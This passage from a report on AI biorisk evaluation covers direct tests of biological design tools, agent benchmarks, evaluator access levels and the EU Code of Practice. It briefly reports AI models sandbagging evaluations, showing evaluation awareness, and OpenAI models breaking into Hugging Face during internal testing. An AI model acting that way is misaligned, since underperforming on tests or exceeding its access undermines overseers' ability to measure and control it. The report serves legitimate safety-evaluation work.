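Pannu and colleagues, like Smith and colleagues, think that each type of model needs its own tests, but they favour direct tests more strongly and want developers to run them before release. They prefer computational tasks with a measurable result to methods that rely heavily on human judgement, because other people can repeat a computational task and get the same answer. They also want developers to decide in advance what score would be unacceptable and how they would respond to it. More than 100 people, many of them academics who build these models, have signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate their systems before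 release. The commitment didn't define which capabilities count as dangerous, and Pannu and colleagues hoped to do so.

For results that need laboratory confirmation, one suggestion is to run what the US government has called "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which would use harmless stand-ins, much as human trials do.

### What a direct test measures

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced BioRiskEval, one of the first direct tests for biological models. The team included researchers from Scale AI, an AI data company, and SecureBio. BioRiskEval measures in three ways how well a genome model performs on tasks involving viruses that infect humans.

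The first is how well the model predicts genetic sequences. A genome model works a little like a language model, except that it predicts the next letter of DNA instead of the next word. The standard measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of letters in the sequence and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the letter that actually came in position i. DNA has four letters, so a model that guessed at random would give each one a probability of 1/4 and have a perplexity of 4. A model that always gave the right letter a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1. Low perplexity on a group of viruses means that their sequences look familiar to the model. BioRiskEval has more than 10 million sequences for this test.

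The second is how well the model predicts the effects of mutations. Laboratories have already measured how thousands of small changes affect the way certain viral proteins function. The model scores the same changes, and evaluators compare the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of mutations and d is the difference between a mutation's two ranks. Say the experiments put five mutations in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model puts them in the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of the ranks are off by one, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean that the model's ranking told the evaluators nothing. This test uses about 156,000 mutations from 16 sets of experiments.

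The third measure is how well the model's internal data predicts virulence, or how severe an illness a virus causes. Evaluators compare the predictions with published measurements from animals. This is the least reliable of the three measures because there are only 369 measurements, all from one type of virus. A model that does well on it might do much worse with other viruses.

None of the three measures requires the model to design anything. Chan and colleagues describe a series of increasingly advanced achievements, from predicting a protein's function, through designing a protein and then a genome, to building a living organism with hazardous properties. BioRiskEval mostly tests the least advanced of these. A good score is a reason to investigate the model further, but it is weak evidence that somebody could use the model to make a working virus, let alone one that spreads.

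There is also no agreed danger level. Evaluators can compare chatbots with virologists, but design tools lack a similar human baseline because virologists don't rank thousands of mutations unaided. Wei and colleagues instead compare their results with those of a model whose developers had not excluded viral data. This shows whether excluding the data made a difference, but not how much ability would be dangerous. A rise in correlation from 0 to 0.2 might be statistically significant but still useless for picking one good design. Pannu and colleagues advise setting thresholds in advance, but this is hard to do until someone has worked out how these scores relate to laboratory success.

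### How the case against direct tests has held up

Smith and colleagues were right that biological design tools are varied, which limits where BioRiskEval can be used. It suits genome models, but evaluators would have to adapt it for many protein models, and it cannot be used to assess software that automates experiments. Building a full set of direct tests for all eight categories in the Global Risk Index would take many projects the size of BioRiskEval.

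The information hazard they warned about looks partly avoidable. Wei and colleagues worked on computers with measurements that other scientists had published, and made no new organisms. But this approach works only for questions that earlier experiments have answered. An evaluator who wants to know whether a tool can create something both new and dangerous still faces the problem Halstead described. Publishing a test also carries some risk, because a paper about a safeguard's limits will interest people who want to get around it.

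The case is weakest where it assumes that the existing literature is sufficient. Some developers had excluded hazardous data from training and reported that their models then performed poorly on the excluded subjects, which a reviewer would reasonably have found reassuring. The literature couldn't show whether this would still be true after a user modified the model, because nobody had done the experiment. Wei and colleagues did it and concluded that data exclusion can't be relied on as the only safeguard for an open-weight model.

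That suggests a more specific rule than "literature first". A review is probably enough to dismiss a tool that has no relevant function, which is true of most tools. Where a tool has a worrying function and seems safe only because of a safeguard, someone should test the safeguard before anyone relies on it. The index already helps with this, since Zakaria presents it partly as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment. Thirteen tools, or 28 including the Amber ones, is a manageable number to assess.

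The UK government appears to be moving in this direction. In 2026 its AI Security Institute advertised for a scientist to evaluate specialised biological models directly (*Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*). The scientist would turn broad worries about these models into measurable questions and study whether safeguards for them can work. They would also check whether good results on a computer carry over to the laboratory, using published experiments, expert review and, where appropriate, outside laboratories. For most biological design tools, nobody has published an answer to that last question, and without one, neither a Red rating nor a high correlation can be converted into an estimate of risk.

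## What happens when language-model agents use biological design tools?

Most biological design tools take skill to choose, install and run. This difficulty has limited who can misuse them, though nobody intended it as a safeguard. An agent might now choose, install and run the tools for someone who can only describe what they want. More people could then misuse existing tools, even if the agent knew no new biology.

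### RAND's study of choosing and running tools

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models, four closed and three open-weight, for RAND on the early stages of using biological design tools. They had in mind a person with some life-sciences training but no experience with specialised design tools.

A set of 61 questions tested whether agents could choose a suitable tool. Of these, 32 asked directly which program would be best for some function, such as designing a protein. The other 29 described a goal that carried some risk, and the agent had to work out which tool would serve it. Agents could search the web, and they answered each question in two formats, by picking from a list of 53 tools and by naming a tool without the list.

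Many models scored at or near 80% on the plain questions in both formats. On the scenario questions, many scores were between about 30% and 70%. Refusals explain part of the drop, especially for the closed models, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The scenario questions may have been harder, because the two sets contain different questions.

With so few questions, small differences between models mean little. The standard error of a score is at most about

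√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For a score of 80% on 32 questions, that is 7 percentage points. A fall from 80% to 50% is probably real, but a gap of five points between two models could easily be chance.

For the two case studies of operating a tool, Lee and colleagues chose tools that the Global Risk Index had marked for immediate attention. In one, the agent had to reproduce a calculation from the paper that introduced the tool, after the researchers had removed the tables containing the answers. In the other, it had to use a protein design model to produce one new version of a given protein. The researchers checked whether the agent had run the right parts of the software and handled the data properly, but not whether the new protein would work.

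Agents often succeeded, but few did so every time. In many failed attempts, the agent took a sensible approach but made a single mistake. Grok 4.3 frequently gave up on the design task because the computer had no graphics processors, although its instructions stated that it could work without them.

Small mistakes matter a lot in long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The agent would succeed in about 36% of its attempts (0.95²⁰). If a user caught half of the mistakes, it would succeed in about 60% (0.975²⁰). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Lee and colleagues think a careful user could make the agents much more reliable, even one who doesn't know the tool. Their tests gave each agent one prompt and no further help, so they may understate what a person and an agent could do together.

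The researchers also varied how much biological detail the prompt contained, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More detail helped with one harmless, well-studied protein. With another protein, the agents did worse as the detail increased, possibly because the extra detail distracted them from data they needed. Refusals by the strongest models make that result hard to interpret, however. In the other case study, detail had no consistent effect. Biological expertise may therefore help less in directing an agent than one would expect, at least when the agent's problems are with files and software.

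Open-weight models were about as reliable as closed ones on the harmless protein, but the task was too basic to distinguish between the most capable models, so the two groups may still differ in their ability at biological design. The study also had no human baseline, so it doesn't show how much better a person would do with an agent than without one.

### ABLE and a whole design project

RAND's tasks covered only the beginning of a design project. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) goes further. BAIM is short for "biological AI model". In this SecureBio test, the agent works on a computer to modify a protein from a virus that infects people. The researchers withheld the virus's name, the property the agent has to change and the scoring details.

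ABLE has one planning task and eight execution tasks, which include looking up information, choosing tools, running a design tool and judging its results. Scores on each task range from 0 to 1. The agent receives the correct answers to earlier tasks where it needs them, so a mistake doesn't carry over into later ones. Of the 15 models in the study, seven refused every task. Eleven specialists did three of the nine tasks without AI. The table compares their average scores with those of the two best models.

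| Task | Specialists | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the project | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Running a protein design tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choosing the best designs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The gap in planning is less impressive than it looks because the specialists had one hour and a language model graded the plans for completeness. Both conditions favour a system that can write a long answer quickly.

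The scores for running the tool are more relevant to the worry about inexpert users. Specialists who had used such tools before averaged 0.94, those who hadn't averaged 0.72, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between the two. We'd expect experienced specialists to score higher if unfamiliarity is a barrier, but only four specialists lacked the experience, so the difference between the groups is very uncertain.

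Two open-weight models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, averaged only 0.48 and 0.29 on this task. They often stopped before using the tool. When Cai and colleagues excluded those runs, the averages rose to 0.96 and 0.97. Better software around the models might have prevented many of the early stops, in which case the low scores largely reflect a failure of elicitation.

Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get full marks at least once on all eight steps of execution. That is a much weaker achievement than finishing the project. It got full marks every time on four of the steps, and on the others in 30%, 30%, 50% and 60% of its runs. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating success on the whole project by multiplying the rates for the separate steps:

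0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027

If success on one step doesn't affect the chance of success on the next, Gemini 3 Pro would complete the whole project perfectly about 3% of the time. An attacker might not need perfection and could try many times, but would then have to work out which attempt was good. The model chose suitable tools without difficulty, and did worst on steps that required it to connect biological theory with evidence about the particular protein.

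In mid-2026 SecureBio tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's external filters switched off. The model refused to do the highest-level planning, but it had the best results so far on every ABLE task it attempted. SecureBio's scientists also manually explored a version without refusals and found it a real help to experts, who still had to supply judgement and perspective that it lacked.

### ABC-Bench and the comparison with experts

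*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on computer work closer to the laboratory bench. One task is to design pieces of DNA that will join correctly, and another is to program a robot that measures and mixes liquids. A third, hazardous task concerns the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The researchers tested eight models and compared them with biologists who had a PhD or similar experience and at least two years of programming in Python. The biologists had up to five hours for each task and spent 175 hours in total.

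The experts averaged 0.33 on DNA design, 0.20 on programming the robot and 0.22 on the screening task. Every model that attempted a task beat the median expert on it, and two models programmed the robot perfectly in all ten runs. The models were weakest on the screening task, which has no published method to follow.

The experts' scores reflect their programming as well as their ability to design DNA. ABC-Bench presents each task as a programming problem, whereas a biologist would normally use a dedicated design program or work by hand. Some experts understood the biology but made mistakes in their code. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* suggests that the screening task may be the more relevant comparison, because it depends more on biological creativity and the experts were most competitive there.

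The experts' scores also varied widely. On DNA design, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75, more than twice the experts' mean, but that put it only at the 58th percentile of the twelve experts. About five of them must have done at least as well. Those five would account for at least 3.75 of the roughly 4 points that all twelve scored in total, so the other seven must have scored close to zero. This suggests that the models outdid the many experts who struggled with the format, but that not all of the models were better than the experts who coped with it.

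Kim and Romero (2026) got a contrasting result in *Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design*, which gave agents 76 harmless design tasks. The agents had to plan, run tools, evaluate the results and try again. The Romero Lab reports that the best agents scored higher than a fixed automatic procedure (54.5) but well below the human expert (61.7). Guidance on the workflow improved the agents' choice of tools but not how thoroughly they evaluated their designs. Together with RAND's results, this suggests that agents have largely learned which tool to use but are less reliable at judging its output.

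### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

An agent may not need a copy of the original tool. SecureBio's ReproBAIT test has an agent rebuild biological AI models from the papers about them. The railfree variant of GPT-6.2 Astra reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance.

The Frontier Model Forum discusses this possibility in its July 2026 brief. Some developers keep their tools private or give access only to trusted users. If an agent can build a reasonably good copy from public papers, data and software, those restrictions protect less than they seem to. They still slow people down, and an agent would still need to obtain the computing power to train a large model. But a developer who withholds a tool and publishes detailed instructions for building it should no longer assume that few people could follow them.

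The Forum's central argument is that agents and biological tools may create greater risks together than either does alone. An agent could help a beginner use a tool, or help an expert combine several into a longer workflow. The Forum also worries that agents will eventually do more of the work with little human involvement, which would make harmful activity harder to notice or interrupt.

The evidence for easier access is considerably better than the evidence for more dangerous designs. In both RAND's study and ABLE, agents did work that used to require specialised skill. None of these tests shows an agent helping an expert make something that the expert couldn't otherwise have made, and the models tended to do worst where they had no established method to follow. The brief is preliminary and mostly describes what may happen. It comes from an industry group whose members build many of these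 agents, so the group has little reason to exaggerate the danger.

### Assessing the combination

Assessing language models and biological design tools separately can miss this kind of risk, even if each assessment is done well. The Global Risk Index considers how easily an outsider can obtain a tool, but the outsider still has to make it work. A new agent can suddenly remove that difficulty without any change to the tool. Similarly, a language model's score on virology questions doesn't show whether it can operate a protein design program.

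A human trial could measure the combined effect with four groups. In this invented example, each group attempts the same harmless design task:

| | Without the design tool | With the design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Without a language model | 2% succeed | 4% succeed |
| With a language model | 6% succeed | 40% succeed |

The tool alone adds two percentage points to the success rate, and the language model alone adds four. An assessor who added the two effects would expect 8% of people with both to succeed, but 40% do, so separate assessments would have missed 32 of the 38 points of improvement. Separate assessments could also overestimate the combined effect if the model and the tool helped with the same difficulty. Cai and colleagues recommend comparing people's performance on ABLE with and without language models, which would provide at least some of the figures in this table.

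Evaluators can't test every combination of language model and biological design tool. Seven models and the 57 tools in the Global Risk Index would make 399 pairs, not counting projects that need several tools. Evaluators will have to start with the most worrying tools and the most capable agents, and repeat the tests when either improves.

The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluations to cover the choice of tools, multi-step workflows and attempts to rebuild or modify restricted tools. It also says monitoring has to change, because the signs of misuse by an agent may be spread over many commands, files and programs that each look ordinary, whereas a single message to a chatbot may reveal a harmful request. The Forum cites experimental work suggesting that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough on their own.

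### From the computer to the laboratory

Liu and colleagues checked one result in a real laboratory. A person gave o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, the instructions for a standard DNA kit and photographs of a robot, and told it where the materials were. The model wrote the robot's program. When the program failed to run, the person passed on the error message and the model fixed the program. All three experiments produced the intended DNA. The model did better than in the simulated version, probably because in the simulation it didn't always check its work. The result also supports RAND's view that even a little help from a user can make an agent much more reliable.

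That was a routine procedure with a commercial kit, where correct instructions almost guarantee the result. Designing a new protein is less certain, because an agent can run the software correctly and still get a design that does nothing. Neither RAND nor the ABLE team made any proteins, largely for safety reasons. Some of ABLE's scores come from other prediction software, so a high score can mean only that one program's predictions agree with another program's design.

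Biological design tools are often wrong, and an agent that uses one will repeat its errors. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that large biological models still perform poorly on cases unlike their training data, particularly the effects of mutations in viruses.

RAND's case studies and ABLE also gave the agents preinstalled tools, which spared them a tedious job. This is probably the least reassuring of the gaps, since a model that can rebuild a tool from its paper is unlikely to have trouble installing one for long. The physical obstacles are more substantial, as most novices in Active Site's trial failed at much more basic work than making and testing a new design. SecureBio accordingly says that its ABC-Bench results don't show that AI has definitively made biological weapons easier to develop.

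The protection that laboratory work provides depends partly on how many designs someone would have to test. If one design in 1,000 works, finding it takes about 1,000 tests on average. If an agent can first discard enough bad designs that one in 20 of the rest works, the average falls to about 20. Lee and colleagues expect the risk to grow as tools produce useful designs in fewer attempts, and note that good filtering by an agent could partly make up for an inaccurate tool. They didn't measure how well agents filter designs, which would require laboratory tests. They say such tests should use safe substitutes for anything dangerous.

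## How much access do outside evaluators need?

An outside evaluator of a closed model can test only the versions the developer provides. SecureBio found the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals because OpenAI had supplied a version with the classifiers off, which SecureBio could not have made itself. ABLE, by contrast, yielded no information about the abilities of the models that refused every task.

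The access an evaluator needs depends on what they want to conclude. One well-documented success shows that a model has a capability, even if the evaluator knows nothing else about the model. Showing that a model lacks a capability is much harder, because the evaluator has to rule out refusals, weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what a developer can grant into model access, information about the model, and testing time. More of each mainly makes it easier to trust a finding that a capability is absent, though more time and information can also expose false alarms.

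### Access to the model

Evaluators who get no access before release have to test the public product. Its safeguards hide some of the model's abilities, usage limits may prevent evaluators from running enough tests, and their findings come too late to affect the release decision.

Black-box access lets evaluators send the model prompts and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues also include reduced-safeguard variants, snapshots from earlier in training and the ability to switch off classifiers. All the variants that SecureBio describes for GPT-6.2 Astra fall into this category. Black-box access can therefore be enough to show that a model can do something dangerous and to find serious faults in its safeguards. It provides weaker evidence that a model can't do something, because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and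 a low score may just mean that they chose poor ones.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. Evaluators may see the probability the model gives each possible next token, some of its internal activity, and the classifiers' labels for each message. They may also be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data).

Seeing the probabilities makes scores more precise. Suppose a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who can only read its answers and asks ten times will get an estimate with a standard error of

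√(0.3 × 0.7 / 10) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points, so one right answer or five would be unsurprising. Reducing the error to two points would take 525 attempts. An evaluator who can see the probabilities reads off 30% at once. The saving is smaller for models that reason before they answer, because the reasoning differs each time and the evaluator still has to sample it.

If a model still fails after evaluators fine-tune it on relevant material, they have much better grounds for saying that it lacks the ability. This matters most for models that users can also fine-tune, either because the developer sells that service or because the weights are public.

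White-box access lets evaluators see all of the model's internal activity, train it more freely, and access the classifiers directly. They can then investigate whether a low score means the model lacks an ability or isn't showing it. Anthropic's measurements of evaluation awareness, for example, relied on internal readings that an outsider with black-box access could not have taken.

According to Charnock and colleagues, white-box methods have proved the most useful for uncovering harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging in open models. As of January 2026, however, outside evaluators had not yet tried them on closed models, so it is reasonable to expect similar benefits there, but they have not been demonstrated. White-box access doesn't require the developer to share a copy of the model, because evaluators can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

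### Information about the model

Evaluators also need information about what they are testing. Charnock and colleagues distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure for four kinds of information. One is training data, which can suggest what a model has learned. The table gives examples of the other three.

| | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model will run | Its standing instructions and permitted tools | Settings used in the product | Design of the software that lets it work as an agent |
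| The developer's own tests | Assurances about the results | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list of safeguards and known weaknesses | Their design and error rates | The classifiers themselves and the data used to train refusals |

An evaluator who can't see a model's standing instructions may conclude that the model lacks an ability when it was instructed not to answer. Internal test results help evaluators judge whether their own findings are typical. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. That assurance was better than none, but METR could not check it. Full transcripts would let an evaluator see whether a low score came from a limit in the model's ability or from a broken tool, though developers might have to remove hazardous biological details first.

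More information is not always useful, because an evaluator with a week to run tests won't have time to read hundreds of pages of internal reports. Documents also can't replace access to the model, since some hidden behaviours are very hard to detect from outputs, even with the full training data.

### Three access levels and the EU's Code of Practice

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels, which they match to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter concerns only the most advanced general-purpose models, and its lead drafters assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

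| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, including reduced-safeguard variants | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and classifier verdicts | Adds full internals and full access to classifiers |
| Information | Mostly minimal | More on settings and internal test methods | Comprehensive |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
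| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |
| Matching term in the Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

They argue that Level 2 access is feasible today. Developers have already provided most of its parts, though not necessarily all at once. OpenAI has allowed fine-tuning on custom data and shown token probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the British and American government institutes several versions of their classifiers and explained how the classifiers work.

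The Code's wording supports this scheme only loosely. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It doesn't tie any of these terms to a depth of access. Evaluation teams must receive "adequate access", which includes, "as appropriate", access to the model's internal activity, gradients (which show how changes inside the model would alter its output) and written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code therefore explicitly mentions white-box access and doesn't reserve it for experiments.

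One of the Code's opening recitals also suggests a higher starting point than Level 1. It says appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. On that reading, Level 2 would be normal for a new frontier model, and Level 1 would be for easy cases. But the Code also tells developers to consider the security risks of deeper access, which a cautious developer could cite as a reason to withhold it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they based their levels on public information, so developers may privately be giving evaluators more access than the levels reflect. Their scheme is more useful for describing what access an evaluator received than for determining what the law requires.

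The Code is clearer about when developers must involve outsiders. They must use qualified independent evaluators unless the new model is safer than, or similarly safe to, one already assessed, or they searched early and couldn't find anyone suitable. If they couldn't find anyone, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The same standard of adequate access applies to internal and external teams.

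Under the Code, developers are also to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release. This covers the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are similarly safe or safer are again exempt.

### Time allowed and time needed

The Code asks developers to allow enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. A shorter assessment wouldn't automatically breach the Code, but the developer would need a reason for it.

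| Assessment | Weekdays of access |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | About 5 |
| GPT-5.5, 2–9 April 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 26 October–13 November 2026 | 15 |
| The Code's example | At least 20 |

The figure for the Claude models comes from Charnock and colleagues, who found no company that gave outside evaluators more than 20 business days of access. An assessment with one week of access doesn't meet even their Level 1, however good the access is otherwise.

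SecureBio had 15 weekdays with GPT-6.2 Astra, a clear improvement, but it received the versions close to launch only on 6 November, which left six weekdays to test them. Twenty business days from the date it first got access would have ended on 20 November, three days after the public release. To allow that much time before release, OpenAI would have had to provide access earlier or delay the launch.

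Whether 15 days is enough depends on how much work evaluators have done beforehand. Question sets like the Virology Capabilities Test are ready to run, which is how SecureBio could report preliminary findings so quickly. In its week with GPT-5.5, SecureBio ran its existing tests, and three specialists questioned the model by hand for about 22 hours in total. A new model is most likely to do something unexpected in an area where no test is ready, but a window of three weeks or less usually leaves no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Evaluators will therefore tend to find only the more obvious problems.

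Even 20 business days is far too short for a large human trial like Active Site's, so developers who want evidence from such a trial before a release will have to rely on trials of earlier models.

A longer testing window may delay a launch, and it ties up staff who have to answer questions and fix access problems. The model may also change so much during testing that the results apply to a version the developer never releases. A sensible compromise would be to give evaluators an early version for the slow work, then let them repeat the quick tests on the final one. Deeper access can also save some time, since an evaluator who sees token probabilities needs fewer runs.

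How much evaluators can do in a given number of days depends on how many people are working. Charnock and colleagues assume the same staffing throughout, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. The Code therefore calls for adequate staffing, computing power and engineering support as well as time.

### Why evaluators ask for particular versions

SecureBio's 2026 assessments show why outside evaluators need access to more than one version of a model. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI switched off the external biological filters, but the model itself still refused some requests. It refused so often on ABLE that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the remaining answers. Virologists also couldn't establish the extent of the model's knowledge of their specialties. In some runs, the model's output stated a refusal but still completed part of the task, so counting refusals would have been misleading.

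That version could not show how the public product would behave, because the product would have its filters on. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a railfree variant, which set a record on one of SecureBio's hazardous tasks. The version intended for launch refused that task outright.

Evaluators also need the versions they test to stay the same while they work. If a developer replaces the model halfway through, a change in score may come from the new version rather than from anything the evaluators did. Charnock and colleagues add that continued access to a fixed version after the developer has replaced it lets other researchers repeat the tests and makes it harder for a developer to publicise only the best runs.

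The tested version should also match the released one. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies, that it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. SecureBio had access to several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported mainly on one "stated to be the representative launch candidate". An evaluator who works through a developer's interface can't confirm this independently, because it can't see which weights produce the answers.

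Outside evaluators can check for changes by repeating some tests on the public model, but they can easily miss one. The four GPT-6.2 Astra variants in SecureBio's chart had very similar scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, so comparing those scores would not have revealed that the refusal rate on one hazardous task went from 2.1% to 100% after OpenAI's correction. Safeguards on the public model may also block the most informative capability tests.

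A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, a short code that changes if any of the weights do. The fingerprint would make it easier to expose a false statement about which weights were tested, but evaluators would still have to trust that the interface had used those weights. Secure hardware could in principle confirm that it had.

As OpenAI points out, a model's performance also depends on the software around it, so two systems with identical weights can perform differently. SecureBio therefore asks for versions whose tools, reasoning settings and safeguards are as close as possible to those of the final product, as well as versions without safeguards. It discloses which versions it received and when, and says publicly if it thinks the access was insufficient. These disclosures let readers see which conclusions depend on the developer's word, though they don't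 solve the problem of verification.

### What developers worry about

Evaluators with deep access learn things that competitors would like to know, such as how a developer selects its training data or builds its agents. Those who work with several companies may pass this knowledge on unintentionally. Evaluators also keep records of the weaknesses they find in safeguards, and these records would help attackers if they leaked.

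Theft of the model itself would be more serious. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and access to its internals might let a skilled person reconstruct parts of it. Charnock and colleagues think leaks by evaluators are unlikely, but a developer can't undo the theft of its weights.

Evaluators might also misuse a model. This risk doesn't rise steadily with the three access levels, because the version most useful to a malicious evaluator is one without refusals, which Level 1 already includes. A developer could therefore reasonably vet people more strictly for chat-only access to that version than for access to token probabilities from a model with all its safeguards.

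The proposed remedies mostly come from other industries. Developers can keep the weights on their own servers, give evaluators temporary accounts that expire automatically, limit each person's access to what the work requires, and log everything they do. Evaluators can sign confidentiality agreements and read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. The Code requires outside evaluators to have information-security procedures and to agree to protect any confidential information they need. It also calls for background checks on contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights.

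These measures reduce the risk of leaks but don't eliminate it. Logs and legal agreements deter leaks and help identify who was responsible, but they don't recover what has leaked. Secure enclaves are sealed computing environments that let people run tests without seeing each other's secrets, but they require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Similar privacy tools need to become more efficient before they can handle very large models.

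An incident in April 2026 shows that the worry about outsiders is realistic. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, partly because one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group also used leaked information to guess where to find the model. Neither outlet described the contractor as an evaluator, and the group reportedly used the model without stealing its weights or attacking anyone. Still, each additional outside account gives intruders another possible way in. The incident supports using expiring accounts and narrow permissions, but it gives little reason to exclude evaluators in particular, since developers already rely on many other contractors.

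Staff time may be the harder constraint. Somebody has to set up the accounts, prepare the variants and answer questions, often just before a launch, and few people have experience of doing this securely. A dedicated contact person and a standard agreement such as AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, would remove some of the negotiation but not the engineering work.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of wider access might outweigh these costs, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. This is their weakest argument, because a company that volunteers for a week of black-box testing has shown only that it considers that much testing worthwhile. Their stronger argument is that banks, drug manufacturers and other firms with valuable secrets routinely manage outside inspections.

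Evaluators also need to protect their test questions. When they test a model through the developer's interface, the questions pass through the developer's computers, and a developer that kept them could train its next model to do well on the test. The Code forbids developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external tests without permission. SecureBio also forbids companies from training on its questions, withholds the answers, and reports only overall scores so that developers can't work on individual tasks. It keeps a second set of questions that it shares with no one, and compares results on the two sets to detect leaks.

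### Evaluators inside the company

Since September 2026, much of the debate has been about embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have prevented the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in happened during internal testing, much earlier in development than outside evaluators usually see a model.

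*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early attempts at embedded assessment. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Even on site, they couldn't question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

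The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised employee-like access. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks every frontier company to do the same and calls for openness about the access evaluators receive. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

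Developers can control sensitive material better when evaluators work on site than when they connect over the internet, but on-site evaluators are more likely to come across secrets unrelated to their work. In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues propose supervision, separate work areas, limits on what evaluators may take away and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. They also recommend that developers grant any request for access unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they tell the evaluator the reason.

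Embedded access is probably less urgent for evaluating biological risk than for overseeing internal agents. Whether a released model could help a novice depends mainly on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, and evaluators can learn a lot about both remotely if they have the right model variants and enough time. A secure room at the developer would be most useful for examining a model's internals for signs of sandbagging and for reading biological test transcripts that are too hazardous to send elsewhere.

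### When the weights are public

Researchers can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and study its internals for as long as they like without asking permission. Wei and colleagues relied on this access, which was excellent by the standards of Level 3, to test whether data exclusion in genome models would survive later modification.

Open release gives outside evaluators the deepest access to a model, but usually only from the day of release, when everyone else gets it too. Evaluators who find a dangerous capability a month later can warn people, but they are too late to influence the release. Public weights also don't come with the developer's internal test results or a full account of the training data, so evaluators have only the information the developer chooses to publish.

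The Code doesn't exempt open-weight models from outside evaluation before release, so a developer that has signed it should arrange one for any model it covers. Most biological design tools fall outside the Code because they are not general-purpose models. They also take far less computation to train. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, roughly 3,300 times as many as AlphaFold 2 needed. A university group can usually publish a new tool without consulting any evaluator.

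The usual objections to access are much weaker for biological design tools. A group that plans to publish its weights next month has few secrets to protect, so it loses little by sending the weights to a trusted evaluator now. The evaluator would need to store them securely until release, and the group would need to spend some time answering questions. Finding evaluators for so many tools is harder, so it makes sense to start with the kinds of tool that the Global Risk Index rated Red.

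## Who is qualified to evaluate, and what can they publish?

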